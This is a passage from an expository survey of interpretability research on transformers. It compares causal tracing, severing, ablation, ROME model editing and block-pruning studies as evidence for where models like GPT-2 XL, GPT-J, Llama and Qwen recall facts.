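Measuring effects in probability could by itself produce a gap of this size. Suppose that the answer starts at a probability of 8.47%, and that restoring each of ten layers adds 0.1 to its logit without changing the other logits. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 0.8 points, so the ten separate gains sum to 8.1 points. Restoring all ten together adds 1 to the logit and raises the probability by 11.6 points, 1.44 times as much, even though the layers don't interact. But Zhang and Nanda tested several combinations of window size, corruption and measure, including the logit difference, and typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest two other causes. A window of clean outputs stops corrupted information from passing through the blocks inside it, and several layers may carry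 out one computation that none of them can do alone. They advise researchers to restore single layers first, and to use windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to interpret.

### Severing one kind of block

Restoring MLP outputs shows that those outputs help. It doesn't show whether a clean state *needs* later MLP blocks in order to help. Severing tests this by preventing one kind of block from reacting to the restored state. For MLP blocks at the token "le", the procedure is:

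1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every MLP block at "le".
2. Run it again with the same noise, and insert the clean state at "le" after layer $l$.
3. At "le", overwrite the output of every later MLP block with the corrupted value from step 1. Let everything else react.
4. Compare the answer's probability with the probability after an ordinary restoration of the same state.
5. Repeat for every layer, and then run the whole procedure again with attention blocks frozen instead of MLP blocks.

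If freezing the MLP blocks removes most of the restoration effect, the clean state was acting mostly through them. For example, suppose that after layer 2 of a small model, the state at "le" identifies the Space Needle but contains no information about Seattle. The MLP blocks in layers 3, 4 and 5 each respond to the building's identity by adding information that raises the logit of "Seattle" by 2 once later attention blocks carry it to the end of the prompt.

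| Clean state inserted after | Ordinary restoration | MLP blocks frozen | Attention blocks at "le" frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Layer 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Layer 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After layer 2, the state is useful only because later MLP blocks process it, so freezing those blocks removes the whole effect. After layer 5, the state already includes their outputs and no longer depends on them. The gap between the first two columns shrinks by 2 at each layer, which is the contribution of that layer's MLP block.

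In GPT-2 XL, freezing the MLP blocks removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such transition. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Inserting the state at a higher layer leaves fewer MLP blocks to freeze, and none remain after the top layer, so the gap must eventually close. The evidence comes from the depth at which the gap closes and the contrast with attention, which has just as many blocks to freeze.

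But this comparison can understate attention's contribution. Meng and colleagues froze attention blocks only at the subject token itself, so the blocks at later tokens could still read from it and carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Moreover, only one state is restored to its clean value in each run. The attention blocks at "le" collect information from "Space" and "Need", which are still noisy, so they add little clean information even when they aren't frozen, and freezing them at their corrupted values has little effect. This small effect shows that a state already in place at "le" doesn't depend on attention at that token in later layers, but attention may still have been important in building that state.

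### GPT-J and the early attention effect

This limitation matters in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, again with ten noise samples per fact and windows of ten layers. The paper introduces MEMIT, a method for changing thousands of facts in a model at once, and used the traces to choose which MLP blocks to change. The overall pattern matched GPT-2 XL, with MLP blocks important at the last subject token and attention important at the last prompt token. Freezing the MLP blocks opened a large gap between the new curve and the original, and the gap shrank after layer 8. Freezing the attention blocks did not move the curve.

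The one clear difference was that restoring the attention outputs of GPT-J's earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect of its own. The MEMIT paper attributes this effect to the model recognising names that span several tokens, and cites the severing result as evidence that attention does little to mediate the recall of facts about the subject. Meng and colleagues had found the same early effect in their earlier traces of GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. They suggest that a model with fewer layers may have to assemble the name within a layer or two.

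The two findings are compatible because restoring and severing test different things. An attention output saved from the clean run already contains clean information from "Space" and "Need", so restoring it can have a large effect by making that information available to the later MLP blocks. Severing tests whether a clean state at "le" acts through *later* attention blocks at the same token, which isn't necessary if the state already contains the full name.

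Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models from four families, with 100 correctly predicted facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP blocks had the main restoration effect at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in models that DeepSeek had built from Qwen, early attention blocks had a large effect too. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers in which each kind of block had its most concentrated effect, and recorded how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

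| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen-based models, where restoration had made it look most important. To settle the conflict, Choe and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and measured what share of the model's top 50 output tokens were plausible facts about the subject. Zeroing early attention blocks in the Qwen-based models lowered that share substantially. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention's influence because information can flow around a blocked attention layer.

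That is a reasonable reading, although their final test changed both the intervention and the output measure, and one larger Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. It is also uncertain whether attention or MLP blocks have the larger effect in Qwen. Choe and colleagues ranked attention first, but Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that MLP blocks had the main early effect and attention a secondary one. Both studies found an early attention effect in Qwen that the severing test alone would miss.

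Park and Jo also traced LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one. All four models had an early MLP peak at the last subject token and a late attention peak where the answer appears, so the pattern isn't confined to older models or to one way of training. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. To compare models that lose different amounts of probability under noise, Park and Jo divided each fact's gain by the amount lost:

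$$100 \times \frac{\text{indirect effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

A score of 0 means that restoration had no effect, and 100 means that it brought back the full clean probability. The division makes scores comparable across models, but it also gives a fact whose probability fell by 1 point as much weight as one whose probability fell by 90.

### Does the result depend on the noise?

Meng and colleagues tested several versions of the corruption. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, a third of the usual amount, did so little damage that there was almost nothing to restore. Uniform noise between minus and plus three standard deviations gave smaller but measurable effects, as did noise that matched the average and correlations of real embeddings. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat weaker but stayed at the last subject token,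 so they don't simply collect at the last corrupted token.

All these checks still used random noise, which produces embeddings that did not occur in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with their method of swapping subjects, which keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary factual one. They built 145 pairs of prompts and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

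Their experiments on another task suggest why noise can give misleading results. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names, certain attention heads attend to that name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. After a swap, they kept their usual pattern but selected the other name. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise had apparently damaged this mechanism as well as removing the information, so restoring the right component only partly repaired the answer.

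However, noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave MLP peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't call the original result illusory, but they recommend swapping wherever a suitable substitute exists.

The output measure matters at least as much. With swapped subjects, the last subject token looked far more important than the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the original corruption method, the ratio of the last token's effect to that of the middle tokens was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the order reversed. The 0.77 needs some caution, because noise doesn't imply a particular wrong answer and Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the paired prompt. Still, the special role of the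 last subject token depends partly on the choice of probability as the measure.

Some later work uses logits instead. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models whose MLP blocks contain many alternative sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them. It scores a restoration by the logit of the true answer minus the logit of a chosen false answer. For the location of Virginia State Route 33, for example, the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan".

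### Sufficient or necessary?

Restoring a value tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer when the subject is corrupted, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary for the answer when everything else is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests aren't symmetric, and their two logic gates show how much the results can differ.

| How two components produce the answer | Ablate one | Restore one |
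|---|---|---|
| Both must work (AND) | the answer disappears | nothing happens |
| Either is enough (OR) | nothing happens | the answer returns |

So restoration misses both components of an AND gate, and a component with no restoration effect may still be indispensable.

The tests also give different results when one component feeds another, as attention and MLP blocks do at the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP block responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Ablating either component destroys the answer. But in a run where random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back the whole answer,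 because its clean value already reflects what the head supplied in the clean run. The restoration test therefore attributes the effect of both components to the neuron.

The same caution applies to the 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention in GPT-2 XL. An MLP output saved from the clean run depends on all the clean attention outputs below it. If attention assembled the subject's name and MLP blocks then used it, we would expect a large MLP effect and a small attention effect at the last subject token, even if the answer needed both equally. The ratio of about four to one compares how well each kind of output repairs a corrupted run, not how much damage removing each kind would do.

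Sufficiency also depends on what the corruption leaves intact. The words "is in the city of" are free of noise in every run, so the model can still tell that the answer should be a city, and restoring a block that establishes only this has no measured effect. In GPT-2 XL, restoring even the best window of MLP outputs recovered only about a third of the lost probability on average, so "sufficient" here means sufficient for part of the effect.

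*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends combining restoration with ablation, using unrelated states as controls, and testing on prompts not used in the search. Park and Jo added an ablation of MLP blocks to their traces, and the damage was concentrated at the last subject token in the same early-to-middle layers. Restoration and ablation therefore point to roughly the same depth for MLP blocks at that position. For early attention blocks, the zeroing experiments by Choe and colleagues suggest that at least some models depend on them much more than severing implies.

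## Do these traces show that middle MLP blocks recall facts?

The traces are good evidence that MLP blocks at the end of a subject's name help produce the answer, but they can't show that the weights of those blocks store the fact.

Meng and colleagues proposed the recall explanation to account for the early MLP effect and the late attention effect. Under this explanation, each middle MLP block receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds properties of the subject learned in training. These properties accumulate over several layers at the subject's last token, and attention blocks in higher layers then copy the sum to the end of the prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the MLP blocks at the last subject token, "le", would add properties such as being a tower and standing in Seattle. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any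 fact equally well.

This explanation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- the model uses the block, so changing the block's output changes the answer;
- the block stores the fact, so its weights supply information that its input didn't contain;
- the block is the best place to edit the fact, so changing its weights works better than changing another block's.

Suppose block A responds to the Space Needle by adding 3 to the logit of "Seattle". Block B amplifies whichever city is already in the residual stream, so it adds another 3, and block C adds nothing. Removing either A or B lowers the logit, so the model uses both, but only A stores the fact. A researcher could still retrain C to add 10 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. The model would then answer "Paris", although C neither stored the original fact nor helped to recall it.

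### MLP blocks as key-value memories

The storage claim builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who described the MLP block as a kind of memory. Leaving out constant terms, they write the block as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, and $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ (a row of the first weight matrix) and a value $v_i$ (a row of the second). The neuron compares the input with its key and, if they match, adds its value to the output in proportion to the match. If an input scores 3 against one key and −1 against another, the first neuron adds $3v_1$ and the second adds nothing. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention blocks.)

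Any MLP block can be written this way, even one with random weights. To find out whether trained keys and values mean anything, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They chose 160 neurons at random, ten per layer, and found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that most strongly matched each neuron's key. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

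The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and took the top token. If a neuron stores what usually comes next, this token should match the word that followed the opening to which the neuron responded most strongly. Up to layer 10, the two almost never matched, and then the match rate rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but even in the upper layers nearly all values fail the test. Single neurons also rarely determined what a block contributed. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the block's output was not the top token of any value.

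So neurons respond to patterns that people can recognise, and some of them promote a fitting next word. But these patterns in text need not be facts about the world, and the evidence is a correlation between activations and text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats these neurons as memories. It compares them with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal vectors into readable parts, and finds them nearly as readable. That does not show whether they hold facts.

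### Blocking the route from the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the proposed route by blocking it. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. Since only attention blocks move information between tokens, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens. An attention head computes a score for each available token and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, so they set the chosen tokens' scores to minus infinity to make their weights zero. They did this for all heads in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J.

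Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, such as "is in the city of", lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the question first and about the subject later. The intervention doesn't fully isolate the subject's contribution, because softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining tokens, and some information about the subject may already have spread to other tokens in lower layers. Even so, the result agrees with the late attention effect in the traces and doesn't depend on adding noise.

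Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's last token contains by the time attention reads it. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Their attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The rate rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL and 19.3% for the best single embedding.

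They then set the outputs of either the MLP blocks or the attention blocks to zero at this token in ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP blocks lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

This is stronger evidence for storage than the traces are, because most of the related words are absent from the embeddings and don't appear later without the early MLP blocks. But it is still indirect, because a model without those blocks may fail to work out which subject the name refers to, and then no later block could add the right properties, wherever they are stored. The attributes rate also measures how many related words are available, and the model's answer to a particular question may not depend on most of them. And the damage came from removing *early* MLP blocks, so even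 if the result does reflect storage, that storage isn't confined to the middle layers.

The attention step selected information as well as copying it. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of each attention block's output, at the end of the prompt, was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Blocking attention to the subject cut the 68.2% to 30.2%. Yet at the subject's last token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the layers where attention picked it out. Attention blocks therefore selected one property from many, presumably using the relation, which had reached the end of the prompt earlier.

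Attention weights may store some of the facts. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. These percentages are approximate because the check applies each head to raw token embeddings, while in the model a head receives vectors that earlier layers have processed. They are still evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which MLP blocks recall facts and attention blocks only move information between tokens.

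### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues looked for direct evidence of storage by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a lookup table. The key is now the whole vector of neuron activations, where the earlier view had one key per neuron, and the value is the block's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

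1. Run the model on several texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the block's neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

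$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as required.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when they were made at the subject's last token and at layer 18, close to the peak of the MLP traces.

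A successful edit shows only that the block can supply a fact about the subject, because the search in step 2 selects $v_*$ for producing the new answer. It doesn't confirm that the block normally recalls such facts. Block C in the earlier example would pass the same test.

Hase and colleagues then tested whether the traces predict where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. If editing works best where a fact is stored, and tracing locates that place, edits should succeed more where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

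They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain. A value of 1 in this table means all of it:

| Edit | Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, new false answer | probability of the new answer | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, new false answer | the same, on reworded prompts | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| ROME, new false answer | average of three scores | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |
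| Fine-tuning five layers, true answer despite noise | probability of the true answer | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The first row makes the case look slightly stronger than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But scores on reworded prompts had much more room to vary, and tracing explained at most 2.4 percentage points of extra variation in them. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either. For the task in the last row, which was designed to resemble causal tracing, the researchers trained the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. This task produced the strongest link, but tracing still added only about 3 points.

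The two sets of results are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Suppose that three facts have their tracing peaks at layers 3, 6 and 9, and that editing works best at layer 6 for all of them. The average tracing peak is then layer 6, which is also the best layer to edit, but the peak for a single fact doesn't predict where editing that fact works best.

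Hase and colleagues interpret tracing as finding where the model carries information about a fact during a run. They treat this as a separate question from where changing the weights will best alter the output, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They credit it with revealing the role of MLP blocks at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. To explain why edits succeed in layers that tracing doesn't identify, they suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) likewise argues against a single compact store of facts.

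This suggestion resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that all middle layers are interchangeable, and it has the same weakness. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. If later layers depend on particular information from earlier ones, it is puzzling that a fact can enter the stream at almost any layer, and Hase and colleagues do not explain why it can.

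### Is the pattern specific to facts?

If early MLP effects reflect the recall of facts, they should be weaker or absent in tasks that need no facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the GPT-2 XL traces on both factual prompts and grammar tasks. For factual prompts, they found the same separation between early MLP and late attention effects, and a weaker MLP effect in the upper layers near the end of the prompt. They did not find this separation when the model had to choose the form of a noun that matches a word such as "those" ("those lucky guys", not "guy").

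When the model had to match a verb to its subject, the order reversed, with attention blocks having their strongest effect around layer 25 and MLP blocks around layers 30 to 35. Niu and colleagues also used ten-layer windows, so the attention peak covers layers 21 to 30 and the MLP peak covers layers 26 to 40. These ranges overlap, which makes the reversal less sharp than it looks from the peaks alone, but MLP blocks clearly don't always act before attention blocks.

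A defender of the recall hypothesis can reply that it only concerns facts, so it predicts a different pattern for grammar. Niu and colleagues object that many individual facts don't show the clean separation either. They also found that methods for locating and editing facts work about equally well on grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, they traced the choice between singular and plural determiners to two neurons. Switching off these neurons shifted the probabilities of "this" and "these" in the expected directions, but accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

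Niu and colleagues' tests of ROME support the same conclusion, although some are open to dispute. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues count this as a failure because the relation should hold in both directions. But the edit did not contradict the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, and Meng and colleagues had stated that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. A failure with synonyms is harder to dispute. After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit had evidently changed what the model predicts after a particular word, but not its information about dentists.

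The depth of the attention step also varies with what the model has to complete. An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL used about 40 prompts of three kinds, with noise on one token, and recorded the layers at which the useful information moved from that token to the end of the prompt:

| Kind of completion | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, not English | ".co." → "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Fixed English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
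| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

We would expect this under the recall hypothesis if facts need more processing at the subject before attention can fetch them, while a memorised string needs little. But the prompts differed in other ways too. The factual prompts tended to have more words between the noisy token and the end, although a few spot checks suggested that this mattered little. The model was also less sure of the factual answers. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original traces. The experiment restored the whole residual stream, so it can't separate the effects of MLP blocks from those of attention blocks in the layers before the transfer.

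### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. Choe and colleagues traced models up to 2025 and found a large early attention effect in Qwen models but not in most GPT and LLaMA models. The effect also appears in DeepSeek's reasoning models built on Qwen but not in the one built on LLaMA, so the difference seems to come from the base model.

The number of layers doesn't explain the difference. Meng and colleagues had linked early attention effects to having fewer layers. But Choe and colleagues found a clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Large (36 layers) and no clear effect in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) or GPT-2 Medium (24 layers).

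Different interventions can also give different results on the same model. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring clean values suggested that early MLP blocks were important. When Choe and colleagues zeroed block outputs instead, the clear drop in plausible facts came from early attention blocks.

Choe and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that these models store many facts in early attention blocks. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which early attention only assembles the name "Space Needle" and the MLP blocks use that name to look up facts. With the early attention blocks at "le" set to zero, the MLP blocks there would have to look up "le" by itself, and they would fail even if they stored every fact about the Space Needle. The drop shows that the model uses early attention, but it would look much the same whether or not the attention weights store facts.

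## Which blocks do the most damage when removed, and at what depth?

In most language models tested, removing several MLP blocks lowers benchmark scores more than removing the same number of attention blocks. Removal usually does the least damage in the deeper layers, apart from the last few. Much of the evidence comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Pruning studies usually delete several blocks at once and measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they cover more abilities than factual recall but can't show what any single block contributes.

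### Removing eight blocks of each kind

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed both kinds of block from Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32. To choose the blocks, they ran the intact model on sample text and compared the residual stream just before each block, $x$, with the stream just after it, $y$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

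The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a block adds a vector at a right angle to it. The score is 0.005 if the added vector has length 1, and 0.11 if it has length 5. The score measures how far a block turns the stream, but not whether later blocks use the change.

He and colleagues removed the blocks with the lowest scores, along with the normalisation step in front of each, and did not retrain the model. This amounts to zero ablation of several blocks at every token position. They computed all the scores once, on the intact model, so the selection ignores interactions between blocks. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent:

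| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 4 attention blocks | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| 8 attention blocks | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 4 MLP blocks | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 MLP blocks | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 |

(For Mistral without eight attention blocks, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, quote 69.7 from a later version of the study.)

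Random guessing would average about 37.5%, because half of the benchmarks offer two options and the other half usually offer four. Removing eight MLP blocks therefore eliminated about half of Mistral's margin over guessing, while removing eight attention blocks eliminated less than 2% of it. When He and colleagues ranked both kinds of block together, their procedure removed about 14 attention blocks from Mistral and 18 from Llama-2-13B before removing any MLP blocks.

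In the last row of the table, removing eight whole layers from Mistral did less damage than removing eight MLP blocks, which is odd because the whole layers include eight MLP blocks. The two removals used separate rankings and may have affected different layers, so another choice of eight MLP blocks might have done less damage. It is also possible that an attention block does harm when the MLP block that normally follows it is missing.

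Other results also suggest that the choice of blocks matters a great deal. When He and colleagues removed four MLP blocks from Mistral, its accuracy on MMLU (four-option exam questions on many subjects) fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. But Tropeano and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Siddiqui and colleagues in which removing four MLP blocks lowered Mistral's accuracy from over 60% to under 30%. The most likely reason is that the two studies removed different blocks. Both studies found that Mistral kept most of its MMLU accuracy without 12 attention blocks.

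The results also varied widely between tasks. Llama-2-13B scored 55.1% on MMLU when intact and 54.5% without either eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks, so the gap in its average score came entirely from other benchmarks. These included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, on which it scored 80.5% without the attention blocks and 63.4% without the MLP blocks. Mistral's largest gap was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. Its accuracy was 82.3% without the attention blocks and 33.6% without the MLP blocks.

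### Does the difference come from size?

An MLP block usually has more parameters (learned numbers, mostly entries in weight matrices) than an attention block. MLP blocks hold 77.8% of the parameters in Mistral-7B, according to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025). Removing eight MLP blocks from it deletes about 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 0.3 billion for eight attention blocks.

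A comparison at equal size gives a less one-sided result. An MLP block is about twice as large as an attention block in Llama-2-13B and nearly five times as large in Llama-2-70B. We can therefore pair removals from the study by He and colleagues that delete similar numbers of parameters:

| Model | Intact average | Parameters removed | Removed as attention blocks | Removed as MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
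| Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | about 1.7 billion | 66.1 (16 blocks) | 61.9 (8 blocks) |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9 | about 6 billion | 71.5 (40 blocks) | 72.5 (8 blocks) |

Removing an MLP block does more damage than removing an attention block in both models, but this may partly reflect the MLP block's larger size. Per parameter, removing MLP blocks does much more damage in Llama-2-13B. In the larger model, the damage per parameter is about equal, since the eight MLP blocks removed hold slightly fewer parameters than the 40 attention blocks.

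Engineers may still prefer to remove attention, because it stores and rereads vectors for every earlier token. Removing eight attention blocks made Mistral 1.23 times as fast, compared with 1.06 times for eight MLP blocks.

### Where is removal cheapest?

He et al. found the lowest scores in the deeper layers, except the last ones, for both MLP and attention blocks, so their procedure removed deep blocks first and then moved to shallower ones. Tropeano et al. computed the same score for attention blocks in five models. Early blocks scored higher in the Mistral and Llama models, but in the two Qwen3 models only the first block scored noticeably higher than the rest. Tyukin, Dovonon et al. (*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*) found that dropping deeper attention blocks from Llama 2 models reduced performance only slightly.

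These results show that deep blocks are cheap to remove, but a proper comparison also requires removing early ones. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed whole layers in order, starting either from the early end or from the late end. They always kept the first layer, and they kept the last because earlier work had found that removing its MLP block can cause severe damage. They compared both orders with a ranking of their own, which removes the layers whose attention heads give the most weight to the first token. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, for which guessing would score about 34%:

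| Model | Share of layers removed | Intact | Early layers removed | Late layers removed | Layers chosen by attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 | 33.4 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 | 34.0 | 46.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 | 40.0 | 54.1 | 57.0 |

Removing early layers was worse than removing late ones in all four models, and it reduced three of them to about the level of guessing. The difference was even larger in perplexity. Removing early layers from Gemma-3-4B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 50,600, while removing late layers raised it to 46. Depth is therefore a useful guide to which layers to remove, but in three of the four models, ranking layers by attention worked better than removing the latest ones.

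Whole-layer removal can't separate attention from MLP blocks. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested attention separately in Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small hybrid model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention path and, in parallel, a state-space path, which carries information along the text in a running state of fixed size. They zeroed one kind of path in a third of the layers at a time and measured MMLU accuracy, which was 56.8% in the intact model:

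| Layers affected | Attention removed | State-space path removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early third | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| Middle third | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| Late third | 55.3% | 53.8% |

Depth mattered far more than the kind of path removed. Removing either path from the early third brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, while removing either from the late third lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. The experiment left the MLP blocks in place, so its results support the depth trend for attention but don't show whether removing attention or MLP blocks does more damage.

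The result also depends on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, the same model scored 51.2% intact, 44.2% without early attention, and 27.4% without the early state-space paths. Both paths move information between tokens, so the state-space path in Falcon-H1 may do some of what only attention can do in an ordinary transformer.

### How many attention blocks can a model lose?

He and colleagues removed attention blocks from Llama-3-8B, which has 32, and measured its average score on four benchmarks, where guessing would average about 31%. The intact model averaged 67.6%. The average was still 67.4% with eight blocks removed and 65.8% with 12. It then fell to 55.4% with 16 removed and 38.6% with 20, a drop that testing only up to eight removals would not have shown.

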